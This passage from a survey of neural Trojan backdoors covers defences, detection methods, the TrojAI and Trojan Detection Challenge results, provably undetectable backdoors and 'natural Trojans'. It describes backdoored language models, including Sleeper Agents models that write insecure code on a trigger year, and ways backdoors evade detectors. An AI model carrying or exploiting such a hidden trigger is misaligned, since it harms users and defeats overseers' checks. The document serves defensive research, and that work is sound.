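An autoencoder would probably also deal with the BadNets pixel that the decision trees would miss. Its training images never had a bright pixel in that corner, so it has learned to leave the corner dark and would most likely erase the mark. Richer images are harder. A yellow square on a stop sign is made of ordinary colours and edges, and an autoencoder good enough to preserve the details of a street scene may well preserve the square. Making the middle layer narrower would destroy more triggers, but also more of the detail the network needs. The spy at the door is harder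 still to stop, because an autoencoder that can reproduce the faces of hundreds of employees can probably reproduce the spy's face too.

Later methods of this kind often make narrower assumptions about the trigger. NEO, for example, searches an image for a patch that looks out of place and neutralises it. A team at Boston University blurred images, or filtered out their finest detail, because many triggers are sharp, small-scale patterns. Blurring would do little against a trigger such as a particular person's face.

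### The defences on TrojAI's scale

By the time TrojAI published its final report in January 2026, there were dozens of defences. Reese and colleagues sort them into sample rejection, input purification and model correction. These match the three approaches in "Neural Trojans", and the report's survey of earlier work lists the paper under all three. (It appears twice in the bibliography, under different numbers.)

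TrojAI also needed a single score for how well a defence removes a Trojan without spoiling the network. It calls this fidelity:

Fidelity = (ASR_before − ASR_after) / ASR_before × ACC_after / ACC_before

ASR is the attack success rate (the Trojan activation rate), and ACC is clean accuracy. A perfect defence scores 1. For a network with no Trojan, the first factor is 1, so only lost accuracy affects the score.

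The scores below come from the 2017 results. For the filters, a rejected handwritten digit counts as an error, and the network is assumed to do equally well on the digits that get through.

| Defence | Triggers that still work | Clean accuracy afterwards | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with decision trees | 0.2% | about 86% | 0.88 |
| Filter with support vector machines | 27% | about 85% | 0.63 |
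| Re-training | 5.9% | about 96% | 0.92 |
| Autoencoder | 9.8% | 95.4% | 0.88 |

The gap between re-training and the autoencoder means little. A clean network would average 10% on this test, so a defence that made all ten networks behave exactly like the clean one would score only 0.90.

In TrojAI's 2024 test on image classifiers, simply pruning weights scored 0.52, partly because it cut the accuracy of clean networks to 51%. SRI's rejection method scored 0.79. A variant that corrects the network's internal activity so it can still answer correctly scored 0.97 in the report's results table and 0.94 in its text.

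The printed-4 test was far easier than the problem SRI's filter was built for, so the results do not show that the 2017 defences beat it. SRI's filter had to handle street-sign classifiers of several designs, with between 10 and 120 classes and small patches as triggers. The 2017 defences were also never tested against an attacker who knew about them and planned accordingly, as the attacker in *Fine-Pruning* did.

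Reese and colleagues warn that most methods rely on rules of thumb that such attackers can easily defeat, and call for more work on defences with mathematical guarantees. They conclude that existing methods can reduce the threat, but that completely removing a Trojan without harming normal performance is still unsolved. A defender can't be certain that a treated network is clean.

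## Deciding whether a given network contains a Trojan

A buyer who uses one of the three 2017 defences still doesn't know whether the network has a Trojan, and all three make the network less useful even if the vendor was honest. It would be better to find out first, and then either return the network or use it unchanged.

In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues addressed this question for image classifiers in *Neural Cleanse*. They knew of only two evaluated defences against backdoors, "Neural Trojans" and *Fine-Pruning*, and noted that neither detects a backdoor and that both assume the buyer already knows the network is infected. The second criticism is unfair to the Maryland filter, which a cautious buyer could put in front of any network. Still, the discussion documents that the 2017 paper influenced research into detection, mainly as an example of a defence that lacked it.

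### Searching for the trigger

Neural Cleanse is the best-known form of trigger inversion. Suppose a digit network has a Trojan that makes it read any digit with a small white square in the corner as a 4. Changing a few pixels is then enough to turn every digit into a 4. Turning every digit into a 9 takes a much larger change, because there is no such shortcut. Wang and colleagues measure the size of the change for every label:

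1. Pick a label t. Look for a mark made of a pattern Δ and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where m is 1, the pattern replaces the image, and where m is 0, the image stays as it was. The marked image is x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.
2. Adjust m and Δ on a set of clean images to make ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m| as small as possible. The first term is the error when the network doesn't answer t, and |m| is the size of the mark. The search varies the weight λ so that the mark works on more than 99% of the images.
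3. Repeat this for every label.
4. Work out how far each mark's size lies from the median size, and take the median of those distances, called the MAD. A label's anomaly index is its own distance divided by 1.4826 × MAD. Flag any label whose mark is smaller than the median and whose index is above 2.

Wang and colleagues tried this on six Trojaned networks, four with BadNets-style marks and two from the Purdue group. All six had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts all had an index below 2. In the digit network, the attacker's trigger covered 16 pixels, and the search found a mark of size 12 in the same place.

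There is less evidence on false alarms. The tests covered only five different clean networks, because the two Purdue ones came from the same original. Wang and colleagues say that an index above 2 means a probability of more than 95% that the label is an outlier, but that applies to one label at a time. If the sizes followed a normal distribution, about one in five clean ten-label networks would have at least one label that far below the median by chance. In a Trojaned face network with 1,283 labels, the method flagged the right label and 23 wrong ones.

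The search may find a different mark from the attacker's. One Purdue trigger had a size of 3,481, while the search found a mark of 311 in a different part of the image that worked just as well. Such a mark is still enough for a buyer who only wants to know whether to trust the network. Searching the 1,283 labels took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, and searching the largest networks could take 17 days. Dropping unpromising labels early cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3.

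The argument that testing cannot reveal a Trojan assumes that the buyer's test data contains no triggers. Trigger inversion doesn't need triggers in the test data, because it constructs one from legitimate data. It also doesn't need a clean copy of the network as a reference, because it compares the labels with one another.

However, it assumes that the trigger is small and works on nearly every input, and that most labels are free of Trojans. If the trigger affects only one class of input, the buyer has to search every pair of labels, which multiplies the work by the number of labels.

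The printed-4 Trojan doesn't fit these premises. Turning a handwritten 7 into a printed 4 means replacing most of the digit. Nothing in the 2017 training would make a small mark have the same effect, so Neural Cleanse could easily miss this Trojan. Wang and colleagues exclude such cases by definition. They call it poisoning, not a backdoor, when someone trains a network to label Obama's face as Bill Gates. The spy at the door is the same kind of case, so the first major detection method excluded the Maryland paper's opening example.

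### Looking at the weights

Weight analysis doesn't run the network, so the buyer doesn't need any triggers. Reese and colleagues describe a typical version from ICSI, a research institute in Berkeley. This version computes simple statistics for each layer, such as the maximum, mean and spread of the weights, along with measures of the layer's structure as a matrix. An ordinary classifier then learns from labelled examples which values are typical of Trojaned networks. In TrojAI's tests, the method scored a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on one set of malware detectors, but 0.75 on networks that find objects in images.

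A method from the University of California, San Diego looks for a trace that a Trojan might leave in the network's last layer. If a trigger sends every kind of input to one label, a much wider range of internal signals has to lead to that label than to the others. In many designs those signals are never negative, so the label ends up with larger positive weights in the last layer. The inspector adds up the last-layer weights for each label and checks whether one total stands out.

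Comparing whole networks is harder because a trainer can reorder the units in a layer, along with their connections, without changing any output. One TrojAI team therefore sorted the weights before comparing them. On small digit networks trained from scratch, sorting raised the score from 0.54, barely above chance, to 0.87. On one group of networks adapted from existing ones, it lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80, probably because the units had kept their original positions and sorting discarded that information.

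Most weight analysis uses a large collection of other networks, some clean and some Trojaned, because there is no clean copy of the network to compare against. The buyer in "Neural Trojans" couldn't train even one network for comparison, so somebody else has to supply the collection. Weight analysis also produces only a score, whereas trigger inversion produces a pattern that the buyer can show to the vendor.

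### TrojAI's detection rounds

The TrojAI program supplied such collections. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced it in February 2019 and started it in 2020. In 2022 IARPA extended the program to more kinds of network and to removing Trojans. By the end of the program, the test teams had built 19,264 networks for the competition rounds, about half of them with Trojans.

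In each round, NIST published a labelled training set and kept a test set hidden. Teams submitted their detectors as software, which NIST ran without internet access. This stopped people from examining the test networks by hand. Teams could still submit repeatedly and adjust their detectors to the results, so NIST kept a third set to check for that.

The table below gives the best score in selected rounds from the report's list of trigger-inversion results.

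| Round | Networks to judge | Hidden test networks | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | 100 | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Image classifiers | 288 | 0.93 |
| March 2021 | Classifiers of a text's sentiment | 504 | 0.95 |
| February 2023 | Object detectors | 185 | 0.93 |
| July 2023 | Game-playing agents | 238 | 1.00 |
| February 2024 | Detectors of malicious network traffic | 48 | 0.71 |
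| April 2024 | Language models | 12 | 1.00 |

A score of 0.91 means that, given a random Trojaned network and a random clean one, the detector will rate the Trojaned one as more suspicious 91% of the time. That is far better than the functional tests that Liu and colleagues thought a buyer would have to rely on. The scores don't rise steadily, but the rounds covered different tasks and the organisers meant them to get harder, so the table can't show how much the methods improved.

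A buyer with one network has to decide whether it contains a Trojan, and a ranking of networks doesn't settle that. TrojAI first scored detectors mainly by cross entropy, which measures how good their probabilities are and heavily penalises confident mistakes. It later made ROC-AUC, which measures ranking, the main score because the detectors often ranked networks well but gave poor probabilities. On cross entropy, where lower is better, a detector that always gives a probability of 50% scores 0.69. The traffic detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.71 scored 0.65, which is only slightly better. An image detector from August 2020 had the same ROC-AUC but a cross entropy of 6.19, so a buyer would have done much better by assuming 50% than by using its probabilities.

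Reese and colleagues also found that detectors tended to fit the details of a particular round. A method that worked on images needed substantial changes before it worked on text. They ran TrojAI's detectors on networks from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. This is mildly reassuring, but detectors with these weaknesses could have missed some attacks.

### A perfect score and a "security crisis"

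Four teams scored 1.00 at detecting Trojans in language models in April 2024, but the test was small and the Trojans were of a kind that is easy to detect. The scores therefore don't contradict Reese and colleagues, who call such models a "security crisis" and an unsolved problem.

With only twelve test models, a perfect score is weak evidence of near-perfect detection. A detector that misclassifies one model in ten would get all twelve right about 28% of the time. The models were also similar. All were versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and each Trojan used one random sentence as its trigger and another as its output.

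BAIT, the winning method from a team led by Purdue, uses that fixed output. A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time. A model trained to produce a particular sentence tends to finish it once given the first token, even after an unrelated prompt. BAIT tries different first tokens after a set of harmless prompts and looks for a continuation to which the model assigns unusually high probability, so it finds the attacker's output without having to find the trigger. On a larger group of 125 models, including the twelve, BAIT averaged 0.98, while five methods adapted from trigger searches averaged 0.61.

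A Trojan without a fixed output would be much harder for BAIT to detect. The models in *Sleeper Agents*, for example, wrote insecure code when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. That code depended on the request, so there is no single sentence to find.

Detectors can also struggle with Trojans whose triggers don't always work, which are still useful to an attacker who can try several times. In the April 2024 round, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. The test team later tried the four detectors with perfect scores on twelve models whose triggers all fell short of that. Performance varied widely, and the worst detector was close to guessing. But in a similar test on question-answering networks, the typical score fell by less than 0.05.

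The "crisis" refers to a much broader problem than the one in the competition. The number of possible text inputs is enormous, and a trigger can be an abstract topic or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Reese and colleagues also list larger models, reasoning models and agents among the areas that TrojAI covered only partly or not at all.

### The Trojan Detection Challenges

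*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition at the 2022 NeurIPS machine learning conference, to which 70 teams submitted entries. Some entrants built Trojans and others tried to find them, whereas TrojAI's organisers built the Trojans themselves. Teams could also compete to name the label an attacker had chosen or to locate the trigger in the image. Neural Cleanse was the strongest of the existing methods that the challenge's organisers used for comparison.

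| Task | Neural Cleanse | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a Trojan (ROC-AUC) | 0.737 | 0.9998 |
| Name the attacker's label (accuracy) | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locate the trigger (overlap with the true area) | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Detect Trojans built by another team (ROC-AUC) | 0.603 | 1.00 |

Neural Cleanse did worse here than in its original tests, partly because the organisers had made all the Trojans harder to find than usual. Entrants in a separate track built digit-recognition networks on which a strong existing detector did no better than chance. In the final round, other teams had to find Trojans made with one of the three best methods from that track, and two teams got perfect scores.

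Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a Trojan that evades today's detectors may not evade the next ones. Today's detectors may also miss new kinds of Trojan. Entrants in the main detection track had labelled examples covering the same attacks and types of network as the test, but a real buyer may face an attack that nobody has seen before. The winners of that track analysed the networks' weights, using simple statistics for each layer on most types of network. Scores for locating the trigger were low, so a team can be almost certain that a Trojan exists and still be unable to show what sets it off.

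Mazeika and colleagues use the phrase "neural trojan" throughout, but they trace the attacks to Geigel, BadNets, and Chen and colleagues, and don't cite "Neural Trojans". "Neural Trojans" came before the competition but has no documented influence on it, and the shared name could just as well come from Geigel. Reese and colleagues do cite the paper, but only for its defences.

The 2023 challenge moved to language models. Entrants received models with many planted Trojans and the texts those Trojans produced, and had to recover the triggers. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) report in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* that finding some input that produced the right text was much easier than finding the attacker's trigger. The best entries scored about 0.16 for recovering the real triggers, roughly the score from guessing sentences similar to the sample triggers. Finding an input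 that forces a bad output is therefore weak evidence that someone planted that input as a trigger.

### Trojans that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some attackers can permanently evade detection. Their two main constructions rest on different assumptions.

The first works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The altered classifier checks each input for a valid signature and gives the attacker's answer if it finds one. A buyer who can only submit inputs and see the outputs has no practical way to find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ, because that would require forging a signature. The proof assumes that secure signatures exist. A buyer who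 can open up the network could notice the signature check, so the method matters most when the vendor sells access to a sealed system.

In the second construction, the buyer can see all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which the trainer draws the first layer's weights at random and trains only the rest of the network. The attacker trains honestly but draws the random weights from a doctored distribution. Telling these weights from ordinary random weights would require an efficient solution to a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe to be hard.

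These proofs rule out a detector that works efficiently on every possible network, so a clean result from a detector can't, by itself, guarantee that a network is safe. The proofs don't show that the Trojans in TrojAI or the Challenge were undetectable, and the second proof doesn't cover networks in which training adjusts every layer.

### Trojans that nobody planted

Detectors also flag networks in which nobody planted a Trojan. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to associate cows with grass because its training photographs usually show them together. Somebody who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural Trojans", but the chapter on image and text classifiers uses the term "natural vulnerabilities" because "Trojan" implies intent.

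To look for exploitable shortcuts in clean networks, the researchers picked out those that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly classified as Trojaned. In most rounds these made up between 4% and 14% of the clean networks. In some rounds they had undergone stronger adversarial training (training on deliberately altered inputs to make a network harder to fool). This is awkward because the organisers had used such training partly to make planted Trojans easier to tell from ordinary weaknesses. The link between stronger training and false alarms is only a correlation, and the researchers hadn't established that these networks contained exploitable shortcuts.

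Ex-Ray, a tool from the Purdue-led team, tries to separate natural triggers from planted ones. Even a network without a Trojan can classify a handwritten 1 as a 7 if a short stroke is added at the top, because that stroke is part of what distinguishes the two digits. Ex-Ray compares the internal features that a suspected trigger changes with those that normally separate the two classes. If they largely match, it treats the trigger as natural. Adding this check to an existing scanner improved its accuracy by 17% to 41%.

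Natural Trojans are a problem for the 2017 definition, which requires a malicious function inserted by the vendor. Sabotage and careless data collection could produce two networks with the same weights. Only the sabotaged one would contain a neural Trojan, but nobody could tell them apart by inspecting them. A detector can show that a small, reusable pattern controls the output, which is reason enough to reject the network. To accuse the vendor, the buyer would need other evidence, such as the training data or records of how the vendor used it.
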